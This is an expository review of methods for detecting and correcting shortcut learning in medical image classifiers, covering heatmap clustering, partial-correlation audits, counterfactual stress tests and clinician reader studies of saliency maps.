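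Heatmaps can miss a shortcut that is hard to see, even when an engineer knows to look for it. An engineer who suspects blur and examines the right images still gets a heatmap that hardly resembles the blurred area. The blur covered only the background, so a heatmap can miss a shortcut that does not fill the image. The beam direction in the pneumonia task is even harder to identify on a heatmap because it overlaps with the disease. Sun and colleagues tested only visible objects with definite positions, so their recommendation of SHAP applies to shortcuts of that kind.

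### Clustering thousands of heatmaps

A person who looks at heatmaps one at a time can also easily miss a rare shortcut. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps automatically and needs no labels for the shortcut. The user computes a heatmap for every image in a class, measures the distance between each pair, and groups similar ones. A person then inspects any small, unusual group. In a collection of everyday photographs, SpRAy revealed that a network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner.

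The original version of SpRAy compares heatmaps pixel by pixel, so it works best if the shortcut always appears in the same place. Suppose one skin photograph has a ruler at the upper left, another has one at the lower right, and both heatmaps mark only the ruler. The heatmaps have no bright pixels in common, so their similarity is zero. A later version compares how much each internal channel contributed to the prediction, regardless of where in the image it responded. If one channel responds to rulers and another to lesions, the two photographs might have contributions of (9, 1) and (8, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

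In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found that clustering heatmaps and clustering channel contributions gave different results. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma in ISIC2019, a public collection of skin images, and planted a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in some melanoma images. Clustering the heatmaps found the circle, which is always in the same place, but left images with rulers scattered across the plot. Clustering the channel contributions grouped the ruler images together.

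They also clustered the channels instead of the images, treating two channels as similar if the network used them on the same images. This revealed groups that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. An unusual group may be medically valid, for example if it reflects a rare form of the disease, so an expert has to judge each one.

An audit that looks for unusual heatmaps can miss a very common shortcut. If nine in ten diseased images carry a timestamp, the heatmaps that mark the timestamp form the main group, and the rest are the outliers. Pahde and colleagues encountered this problem with timestamps planted in images of the digestive tract. They recommended also inspecting typical examples of each strategy that the network uses.

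### From a suspicious group to a corrected network

Finding a group of suspicious images is the first step of Reveal2Revise, a procedure that Pahde and colleagues extended to reduce the labelling work. From a small set of images with the artefact and a set without it, the user trains a linear classifier on the network's internal features, as in concept activation. This gives a direction $h$ that stands for the artefact. Every other image then gets a bias score,

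$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of its internal features. The user inspects the images with the highest scores, corrects their labels and calculates the direction again. For rulers on skin and pacemakers on chest X-rays, the highest-scoring images that the existing labels listed as free of the artefact in fact contained it.

The procedure locates the artefact within an image by making a heatmap of the bias score instead of the diagnosis. Suppose an image has features (3, 4) and the direction is (0, 1). The score is 4, and all of it comes from the second feature, so the heatmap traces that feature back to the pixels. A threshold then turns the heatmap into a mask. The method worked poorly for the black circle, because the networks responded only to its border and the mask missed the rest.

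The same direction can help correct the network. In the simplest version, the user removes the part of the features that lies along this direction, which changes (3, 4) to (3, 0). If the second feature also responds to dark lesions, this discards real evidence. A more cautious version, reactive projection, makes the change only in images that seem to contain the artefact.

The researchers tested the correction by comparing accuracy on clean images with accuracy after they added the artefact to images of every class. A network that ignored the artefact would be equally accurate on both. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 after reactive projection.

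| Images and planted artefact | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the artefact in all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 0.81 | 0.76 |

All the corrections the researchers tried improved accuracy on images with the artefact, but the black circle still lowered the skin network's accuracy by 27 percentage points. The researchers had also planted these artefacts themselves, so they had perfect labels for checking the result. With a real artefact, an auditor has to rely on labels that the procedure helps to produce, and someone must first recognise the artefact.

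A mask cannot isolate extra brightness because it has no specific location, but the direction in feature space represented it well enough to reduce its effect. This is an advantage over methods such as RRR, which need a mask for every image.

### Comparing a diagnosis with a suspected attribute

Some suspected shortcuts are patient attributes, such as sex. Networks can often predict sex from a brain scan or chest X-ray, even though a clinician looking at the heatmap would not recognise the features the network uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, an audit that does not require anyone to recognise the shortcut. It compares heatmaps from three networks: the diagnostic network under audit, a network trained to predict the suspected attribute, and a reference network trained for the same diagnosis on data in which the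 attribute and the disease are unrelated.

The auditor makes heatmaps of the same test images with all three networks and divides each heatmap into regions. These can be squares, patches that follow the edges in the image, or the regions of a brain atlas. The auditor ranks the regions within each heatmap by average brightness, then takes each region's median rank across all the images to produce one list per network.

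If the audited network uses the patient's sex, its list should resemble the sex network's list. But the lists might also agree because both networks concentrate on the middle of the chest, as any chest network might. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes what the reference network can explain. If $r_{AS}$ is the correlation between the audited and sex networks' lists, and $r_{AR}$ and $r_{SR}$ are their correlations with the reference list, the result is

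$$\rho = \frac{r_{AS} - r_{AR}\,r_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AR}^2)(1-r_{SR}^2)}}$$

For example, when $r_{AR}$ is 0.6 and $r_{SR}$ is 0.5, an $r_{AS}$ of 0.3 gives a partial correlation of zero, because the reference network accounts for all the agreement. An $r_{AS}$ of 0.8 gives 0.72.

Achara and colleagues planted a link in CheXpert between sex and fluid around the lungs. Of 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with the condition, 4,975 showed men without it, and 50 went against the pattern. The partial correlation with Grad-CAM heatmaps was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how they divided the images. It was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in ADNI brain scans, using a 95-region atlas.

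In these extreme cases, 99.5% of the training images follow the pattern, so a network trained to detect the disease is almost a network trained to detect sex, and similar heatmaps are expected. The researchers got more informative results by adding images that broke the pattern, up to 40% of the training set. As the share of these images grew, the partial correlation on the chest X-rays fell towards zero, and accuracy rose for the combination of sex and disease that the network classified least accurately. The plain correlation between the audited and sex networks hardly changed, so the result on these images depends on having a good reference network.

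The comparison also distinguishes the information available to a network from the information it uses. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal features of the audited ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.924, and from those of the reference network with 0.909. A feature plot coloured by sex might therefore look much the same for both networks, although only the audited one had a large gap in accuracy between groups.

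OSCAR calculates a p-value by shuffling the regions as if they were independent. But enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid gives neighbouring regions similar values, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers retrained all three networks from new random starts and found that the correlations were stable, but they reported this test only for photographs of faces.

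OSCAR doesn't need outlines of the shortcut, but it can only test for attributes that have been recorded. It requires the suspected attribute for every training image, enough data to train a balanced reference network, and images aligned well enough that a given region shows the same anatomy in each patient. For the brain scans, the researchers had too few patients to balance the reference data completely.

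A last step maps the regions that contribute most to the partial correlation. Achara and colleagues tested these maps by using them to reduce the weight of the suspect regions inside the trained network, without retraining it. For a ResNet-50 that had learned to use gender to identify blond hair in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Shuffled maps left it at 21.1% on average, so the location of the regions mattered. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for InceptionV3. The signs of a patient's sex may be spread too widely over a chest X-ray for any map of regions to separate them from the signs of disease.

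## Generated "what if" images as stress tests, 2020–2026

Researchers can run the classifier on a patient's image and on a counterfactual image, a generated version with one attribute changed. This is an alternative to mapping regions.

Researchers generate "what if" images for two purposes. To explain a classifier, they alter an image until the classifier's output changes, then examine what they altered. To test a classifier, they choose an attribute in advance, such as the scanner, change it, and measure the effect on the output. An explanation can be useful even if the altered image is medically implausible, because it may show that a corner marker is enough to produce a diagnosis. But an image that tests the effect of changing scanners has to resemble what the other scanner would have recorded for the same patient.

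### Changing an image until the diagnosis changes

Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization*, trained two generators to alter CT images of lung lesions. One generator, $G^+$, raises the classifier's probability of cancer, and the other, $G^-$, lowers it. The training penalises large changes and images that a further network can tell from real ones. It also requires that applying one generator after the other roughly restores the original. The explanation is the difference between the two altered images:

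$$R(x) = G^+(x) - G^-(x)$$

If $G^+$ brightens a pixel from 5 to 7 and $G^-$ darkens it to 4, the difference is 3. If both generators brighten the pixel by 2, the difference is 0, so the picture omits any change they share.

The classifier was right on 80.9% of its test lesions. Its average probability of cancer was 0.47 on the original images, 0.82 after $G^+$ and 0.29 after $G^-$, so the generators changed something the classifier responds to.

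Eight medical engineers rated explanations of 24 lesions on a scale from −4 to 4, without knowing which method had produced each one. The generated explanations averaged 1.92 for whether the picture looked reasonable and 1.76 for whether it made medical sense. The highest averages among three heatmap methods were −1.52 and −1.54, respectively.

Engineers, not clinicians, gave these ratings of plausibility. Katzmann and colleagues also used only lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the study cannot show whether the pictures help anyone notice an error.

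Later methods mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, adds noise to the grid, and then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards another diagnosis. At each step it edits only the cells with the largest gradients, plus a margin. For skin images, those cells make up 20% of the grid.

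The edits changed the classifier's answer for 96.6% of images when it was choosing between mole and melanoma, and for 91.8% when it was choosing between ruler and no ruler. The method was up to 40 times faster than an earlier one. The evaluation did not involve clinicians. The pictures explain a classifier that was built for this method and takes the compressed grid as its input, so a hospital could not apply the method unchanged to a classifier that takes ordinary images.

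Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to the whole approach because it uses one black box to explain another. If a generated image differs from the original in both the lesion and the background, a viewer cannot tell which difference changed the classifier's prediction and which is an artifact of the generator.

Their alternative needs no generator. For an image classified as healthy, it finds the most similar image classified as diseased and a minimal set of its pixels sufficient for that diagnosis. It then moves the values in a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixels' values until the classification changes. On 560 brain MRI images, this worked 85% of the time within a set distance limit, more often than two generative methods did within the same limit.

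The comparison favours a method that searches for small edits, and on skin images the generative methods succeeded more often when larger edits were allowed. A small patch that reverses a diagnosis could also be little more than an adversarial perturbation. But in support of their objection, Kelly and colleagues found that one generator's images were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it made nearly the same change to every patient's image.

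Altered images still need interpretation. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) give this job to a "teacher", which can be a person or a network trained on unbiased data. In one example, a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. To make the classifier label a blond woman "not blond", the generator sometimes turns her into a blond man. Because the hair has not changed, the teacher labels the image "blond" and adds it to the training data. Such images can also expose a classifier's reliance on size, colour or the absence of a feature.

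### Editing findings on chest X-rays

Changing only the chosen attribute in a stress test is difficult because generators, like classifiers, learn correlations from their training images. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest drain, so a generator used to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well. The edited image then cannot show whether a classifier was relying on the drain.

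In *RadEdit* (2024), Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues dealt with this with two masks. An "edit" mask marks where a text instruction applies, and a "keep" mask marks what must stay the same, such as the drain. The generator may slightly adjust the area outside both masks to avoid visible seams. They trained the generator on 487,680 chest X-rays.

For one test, they built a COVID-19 classifier with the flaw that DeGrave and colleagues had described, taking all positive images from one source and all negative images from another. They then removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive images but left the text markers and other traces of the source. For a second test, they removed the pneumothorax from images with a chest drain, which produced 628 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set.

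Each set of edited images was also run through a second, more robust network. For COVID-19, this network was trained on positive and negative images from the same source. For pneumothorax, it was trained to outline the affected area as well as detect the condition.

| Test | Network | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Trained on separate sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
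| COVID-19 | Trained on one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Ordinary classifier | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Trained to outline it too | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second network was meant to rule out faulty edits. If the edits had left the disease in place, this network should have flagged most of the edited images too. This is a sensible control, but the two accuracy columns are not directly comparable. All the edited images are negative, so accuracy on them is specificity, and a network that called every image healthy would score 100%.

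Pérez-García and colleagues also checked whether editing moved the borders of the lungs. They added fluid to images of healthy lungs and had a network outline the lungs. The network's agreement with the original outlines, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 95.5 before editing and 93.9 afterwards. With an earlier editing method that uses a text instruction and no masks, agreement fell to about 80.

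*RoentMod* (2025) avoids the work of drawing masks for thousands of images by editing X-rays from a text instruction alone, such as "right upper lobe mass". Its developers added each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays, and two radiology readers each examined 400 of the resulting images without knowing the instructions. They judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89–99% of the images where they were requested. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the developers left them out of the stress tests.

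The developers then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing classifiers on the results. To make the classifiers comparable, they converted each score to a percentile of that classifier's usual scores. In all four, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. The effect was smallest in the foundation model Ark+, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

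Some of these increases may be correct, because the readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images generated with an instruction to add oedema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35–50% of the images for most other findings. The developers therefore compared the scores with how often the readers had seen each pair of findings together. However, the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% has no baseline.

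Training a new classifier on a mix of real and edited images raised AUROC by 3–19% in internal tests, and by 1–11% for five of the six findings in external tests. It also created a shortcut in the opposite direction. The new classifier tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present, because the instruction for each edited image had named only one finding.

### Changing the scanner

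A different scanner changes the contrast, sharpness and texture of the whole image, which testers usually imitate with simple perturbations. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared such perturbations with generated images and checked both against real images from the other scanner.

Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a set of numbers, called latent variables, and rebuilds the image from them. Both networks also receive the image's attributes $a$, such as its scanner, so the latent variables mainly need to describe the rest of the image. Changing the scanner takes three steps:

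1. Infer the latent variables from the original image and its attributes: $z = E(x, a)$.
2. Replace the scanner in $a$ with the new one, giving $a'$.
3. Decode the same latent variables with the new attributes: $\hat{x} = D(z, a')$.

For example, suppose scanner A records tissue of density $u$ with a brightness of $2u + 10$, and scanner B records it with a brightness of $3u$. If a pixel has a brightness of 50 on scanner A, the tissue has a density of 20, so scanner B would have given it a brightness of 60. The real generator has to learn both rules from images of different patients.

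Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest chest images from one scanner manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. In further experiments they changed the patient's recorded sex, or both sex and scanner. They also used mammograms from EMBED, a US collection, to train networks to sort breasts into four density categories. These networks learned from one scanner model's images and were tested on images from three others. For each training group, the researchers trained three network designs from three random starts each, nine networks in all.

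A real test set from another scanner may also contain older or sicker patients, so the researchers selected real chest images from the other group to match the original test set's mix of age and pneumonia. For the change to IDC, this left 2,542 images, 153 of them with pneumonia. The generated test set had the same size and share of pneumonia. For mammograms, they matched the density categories.

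The baselines were five ordinary perturbations of the original test images: a gamma correction of 1.7 (which mainly affects the mid-tones), 1.7 times the contrast, 1.5 times the brightness, 2.5 times the sharpness, and a Gaussian blur. For each network, the study compared the predicted change in performance with the real one, measuring performance by average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, for pneumonia and by AUROC for breast density.

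| What changed | Results compared | Correlation with real change, generated images | Correlation with real change, best perturbation | Generated images predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest, recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest, scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography, scanner | 27 | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

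The generated images did better in every row. Unlike the perturbations, they also predicted in the chest scanner experiment that networks trained on Philips images would do better on IDC images than on Philips images.

A correlation can be high even if every prediction is far too small. The next table gives the average difference between the predicted and real changes in performance, where lower is better.

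| New scanner | Error, generated images | Error, best perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Chest, IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Mammography, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammography, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammography, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

By this measure, the generated images were much better for two of the five scanners and about the same or slightly worse for the other three. They clearly underestimated the drop on the Senograph 2000D, so a hospital that relied on them would have been too optimistic about that scanner.

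The comparison favors the perturbations because the best of the five is known only afterwards. It also puts them at a disadvantage because each was tested at a single fixed strength, and a stronger one might have come closer to the real drop.

### What a correlation of 0.93 can and cannot predict

The correlation of 0.93 probably comes mostly from predicting whether performance would rise or fall on a new scanner, rather than how well each network would perform. Performance rose on IDC images and fell on Philips images, so the 18 results form two groups of nine. A method that predicts both directions correctly will have a high correlation even if it cannot distinguish between the networks within a group.

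Stammel and colleagues also report a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, that can be used to check this. It is the share of pairs of results that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Eighteen results form 153 pairs, so the reported value of 0.49 means that the method put 114 pairs in the right order and 39 in the wrong order.

Of the 153 pairs, 81 compare a network tested on IDC images with one tested on Philips images. If every network improved on IDC and got worse on Philips, as the averages did, all 81 would be in the right order. Of the 72 pairs in which both networks faced the same scanner change, only 33 would then be correct, slightly fewer than guessing would give. Those 72 pairs are the relevant ones for a hospital choosing between several networks for one new scanner.

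The other chest experiments give better evidence of ranking. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which requires at least 49 of the 72 pairs within a group to be in the right order. When scanner and sex changed together, τ was 0.83, which requires about 90 of 144 such pairs to be in the right order.

The results are also not independent, because the networks share designs, training images and test images, so the researchers gave no p-values. Using eighteen networks makes the averages steadier, but the chest scanner experiment still contains only two scanner changes, and random guessing would get the direction of both right a quarter of the time. The mammography experiment adds three more changes, all from the same original scanner.

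### The generator's assumptions

The method depends on a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which. In the graph that Stammel and colleagues used for chest X-rays, the scanner and the patient's sex each influence the image but not each other. The graph leaves out disease, although in the original test sets about 6% of the images from one manufacturer's scanners showed pneumonia, compared with 2% from the other's.

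This could mislead the generator. In the earlier example, suppose scanner B's patients have pneumonia more often, which makes their lungs look denser. The generator might then learn a brightness of $3u + 6$ for scanner B, where the 6 comes from disease. It would turn the pixel into 66 instead of 60, making a healthy patient look slightly ill. Matching the test sets does not remove this error, because it arises while the generator is learning. With pneumonia this rare, the effect may well be small, but the experiment does not measure it.

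Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, used the same kind of generator and included pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the graph, so the generator can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the scanner. However, this requires disease labels, and a lack of labelled images from the new scanner is a main reason for generating images.

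The generator also has to learn what the new scanner's images look like. Stammel and colleagues trained theirs on images from every scanner in the experiment, including the target, but used no disease labels and no images from the test patients. A hospital could therefore use the method once it had many images from a new scanner, even without disease labels.

Starting from a pretrained generator may reduce the number of training images needed. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted one to the NIH collection so that it could edit the beam direction shown in an X-ray. With 5% of the training images, the edit succeeded in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same images.

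The method also assumes that the generator preserves the patient's anatomy and adds no artefacts. Stammel and colleagues leave evaluation by radiologists to future work. Their comparison with real images offers some reassurance about artefacts, because the test correctly predicted that performance would rise on IDC images, whereas artefacts would more likely have lowered it. Preserved anatomy is harder to define when the recorded sex is changed, since that change is supposed to alter the body. The researchers interpret that test as measuring sensitivity to anything in the images associated with sex, including shortcuts.

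Xing and colleagues tested their generator on a shortcut they had deliberately introduced. They trained effusion classifiers on ten sets of images, each with a stronger link between beam direction and effusion than the last, then used the generator to change the beam direction in the test images. As the link grew stronger, the share of predictions that changed rose from 11% to 47%. AUROC on real test images, which contained the same link, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and was a much weaker sign of the shortcut.

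As a control, they flipped, shifted and recoloured the original images, and the share of changed predictions stayed flat. This rules out a general sensitivity to altered images, but the control images never passed through the generator, so they contain none of its artefacts. A closer control would run each image through the generator with the beam direction unchanged. Still, artefacts alone are unlikely to explain the steady rise, since all the edited images came from the same generator.

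However, the edits may not have preserved the disease. Xing and colleagues used separate effusion classifiers to check images with a changed beam direction, and the result matched the original diagnosis in only 72.6% of cases. Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes by the checking classifiers, whose AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. But some of the 47% may be correct responses to an effusion that the generator added or removed. The increase from 11% is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the 47%.

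They also used generated images to correct the classifiers. In a separate set of runs with the strongest link, adding X-rays with the opposite beam direction to the training data reduced the share of changed predictions from 59.3% to 11.5%. They used different generators for the training and test images because a classifier could otherwise have passed the test by learning the quirks of a single generator.

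### Why realistic images can make a bad test

A realistic generated image shows that such a patient could exist, but not that only the chosen attribute changed. For example, a generator could ignore the patient and return a random real X-ray from the target scanner. That image would pass any test of realism but would be useless as a stress test, because the patient and perhaps the disease would have changed along with the scanner. Most of the *RoentMod* images looked real to the readers, but many had an enlarged heart that nobody had requested.

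A radiologist may also accept a generated image that contains traces of the generator too faint to see. A classifier may still respond to those traces, since Zech and colleagues' networks could identify a hospital from almost any part of an X-ray.

When another classifier replaces the readers, the measured success rate depends on which classifier is used. Xing and colleagues used six public classifiers to judge whether the same edits had added or removed an effusion, and the success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. Results from the six largely agreed on which generator was best, so such checks are more useful for comparing generators than for certifying one.

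Agreement with matched real images is stronger evidence because it tests the prediction the user cares about. But a hospital with enough labelled images from its new scanner for that comparison could test its classifier on them directly. Without enough images, it has to assume that a generator that worked for Philips and IDC will also work for the new scanner.

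## Whether heatmaps reveal errors to readers and monitors, 2023–2026

When a hospital uses a classifier on new patients, the true labels are not yet known. Failure detection means identifying which predictions are probably wrong without those labels. Clinicians can attempt this by looking at a heatmap beside each prediction. A hospital can also use a monitor, a program that turns each heatmap into a number and sends suspicious cases for review.

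### The arguments for and against showing heatmaps

A network can give a pneumonia score of 0.9 because of a cloudy patch of lung or because of a hospital's marker, and the score is the same either way. A heatmap might show the difference, and a clinician would know that the marker is irrelevant. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of arm and shoulder X-rays, gives this reason for showing heatmaps to readers. The argument is strongest for confident but wrong predictions, because readers can't detect the error from the score.

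Interviews with radiologists provide some evidence that explanations can help readers find errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried several kinds of explanation from a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them check individual lesions and find local errors, but it did not help them evaluate how the system had arrived at the cancer's stage.

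In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on heatmaps and other explanations computed after the fact, because they offer false reassurance about individual patients. A bright patch over the lung does not identify what the network detected there. Cloudy lung tissue, the edge of a rib and a texture left by the X-ray machine could all produce the same patch. A reader who already suspects pneumonia may assume that the network detected cloudy tissue.

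The disagreement matters because clinicians often accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. If the argument for heatmaps is right, showing them should reduce these drops.

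### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a model's errors in a study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in JAMA in 2023. Participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Their accuracy was 73.0% on the two vignettes that came without a prediction. Six others came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

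The biased models had obvious faults. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. These heatmaps were faithful but implausible, the combination that should help a reader most.

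The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a full recovery. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the misplaced heatmaps and disregard the predictions.

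The participants were not radiologists, who might react differently to a heatmap that highlights the collarbone. They also answered a web survey instead of treating patients, and each saw at most three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn to recognize a faulty model.

### Reader studies since then

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heatmaps. Clinicians generally liked the explanations, and 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly reported an increase. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

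Several of the larger experiments suggest that clinicians benefit more from the prediction than from the heatmap. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without help to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both, but the last increase was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work with COVID-19 X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. Since neither had an effect, this study does not show whether one is more useful than the other.

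The review also mentions an experiment in which heatmaps did not reduce 92 radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions across 2,760 decisions. Ud Din and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis because the experimenters had designed the explanations by hand. The experiment therefore tests how radiologists respond to heatmaps, but not the quality of any method for generating them.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports one of the most favourable results. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, equivalent to about 30 errors falling to one, and reading time fell by about a quarter. The heatmaps were unusually well placed, with the brightest pixel inside the lesion 91% of the time. However, the radiologists always saw the images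 with heatmaps second, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the same images. Randomising the order would have separated the two effects.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. These studies cover several kinds of explanation. In two studies in the review, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the system, which is the effect supporters of heatmaps hope for.

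How an explanation is designed may matter more than whether one is given. Of the two studies with a positive safety result in Ud Din and colleagues' review, one presented evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other showed similar past cases. Neither used an ordinary heatmap, and they involved only 10 and 16 clinicians. Format can also matter in written explanations. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists using a language model were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses than when it reasoned step by step.

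### A monitor for three sites

A monitor could use a heatmap that clinicians misread. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two networks trained on the NIH collection, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They tested both on held-out NIH images, CheXpert images from Stanford and VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi. Groups of radiologists had agreed on the labels for the two external sets, while software had extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports.

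Each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding counted as one decision. Each network made 303,768 decisions, 262,008 of them on X-rays from the NIH. The main analysis covered flags, the findings that a network reported as present. DenseNet-121 raised only 480 flags on CheXpert and 1,160 on VinDr-CXR, so the evidence about new hospitals comes from far fewer decisions than the total. False alarms made up between 47% and 66% of flags, depending on the network and site.

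The monitor's basic measure of confidence was the margin, the distance between the network's probability $p$ and its threshold $t$ on a logarithmic scale:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.35 gives a margin of 0.23 and a probability of 0.6 gives 1.25. The researchers also ran each network on a mirror image of the X-ray and recorded how much the probability changed, because a large change suggests an unreliable prediction.

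To turn a heatmap into a number, they used anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's weight inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If 60% of the heatmap's weight lies in a region that covers 40% of the image, enrichment is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Hospitals frame the chest differently, and without dividing by the region's area, a tighter crop would raise the share of weight inside the chest even if the network behaved the same way.

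The chest region is a slightly enlarged outline around the lungs and heart. Enrichment can therefore reveal a network that relies on a marker in the corner of the image, but it cannot show whether a heatmap covers the diseased lung or the healthy one.

Before the analysis, the researchers hypothesized that heatmaps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and that heatmaps for false alarms would be less concentrated than those for correct flags. They also expected enrichment to improve a confidence-based error detector at new hospitals.

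### Changes in the heatmaps at new hospitals

The networks still ranked patients well on data from outside the NIH. For the findings each dataset shared with the NIH's, DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on CheXpert and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on VinDr-CXR, perhaps because its Hanoi labels were cleaner. But the NIH thresholds transferred badly. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 to 0.008 on CheXpert, where it found one of 121 cases.

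The heatmaps located disease poorly. For 520 CheXpert findings, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the reference outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline in 88.8% of cases. DenseNet-121's heatmaps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of the annotated NIH cases, but thickening of the lining around the lungs in only 5.3% of the annotated Hanoi cases.

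DenseNet-121's heatmaps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings on CheXpert and four of ten on VinDr-CXR. The average over all flags did not show this decrease because the mix of findings also changed.

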